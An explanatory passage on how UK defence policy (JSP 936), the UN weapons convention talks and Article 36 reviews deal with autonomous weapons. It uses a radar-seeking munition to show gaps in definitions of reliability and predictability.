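The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's five ethical principles for AI into duties that apply throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for them. The principles include reliability and, separately, the mitigation of unexpected or unintended harm.

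The British wording usefully separates reliability from unintended harm, so in principle it covers actions that meet the specification but are unsafe. A munition that recognises every listed radar is reliable, for example, but any harm it does to a friendly crew is unintended. The wording requires that harm to be mitigated but gives analysts no method for finding it. The publication also covers only artificial intelligence, and a munition can be autonomous without it. One that compares radar signals with a fixed library might fall outside the publication and be subject only to the ministry's general safety rules, even though it could attack the same captured radar.

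### The UN talks

International rules are even less specific. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed guiding principles, including that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying a weapon. The principles are not binding and do not describe what an adequate assessment would contain.

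The review conference of November 2026 gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and left it to the group to recommend whether this should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

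The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the 128 parties pushed for binding rules and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The ICRC counts 163 states in favour of negotiating an instrument, but that figure refers to a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

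The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. The scope of this ban will depend on how the treaty defines "unpredictable". The munition's software is predictable because the same inputs always produce the same command, which a developer could prove in a laboratory, but its user cannot predict whether the radar it finds will belong to the enemy. If the definition covered only the software, the munition would count as predictable, so the negotiators need a definition based on the weapon's effects where the user intends to send it.

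In the meantime, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A good hazard analysis can show reviewers which circumstances to consider. If it shows that the munition cannot distinguish a radar captured by friendly troops from one still in enemy hands, lawyers can advise against using it where such captures are likely.
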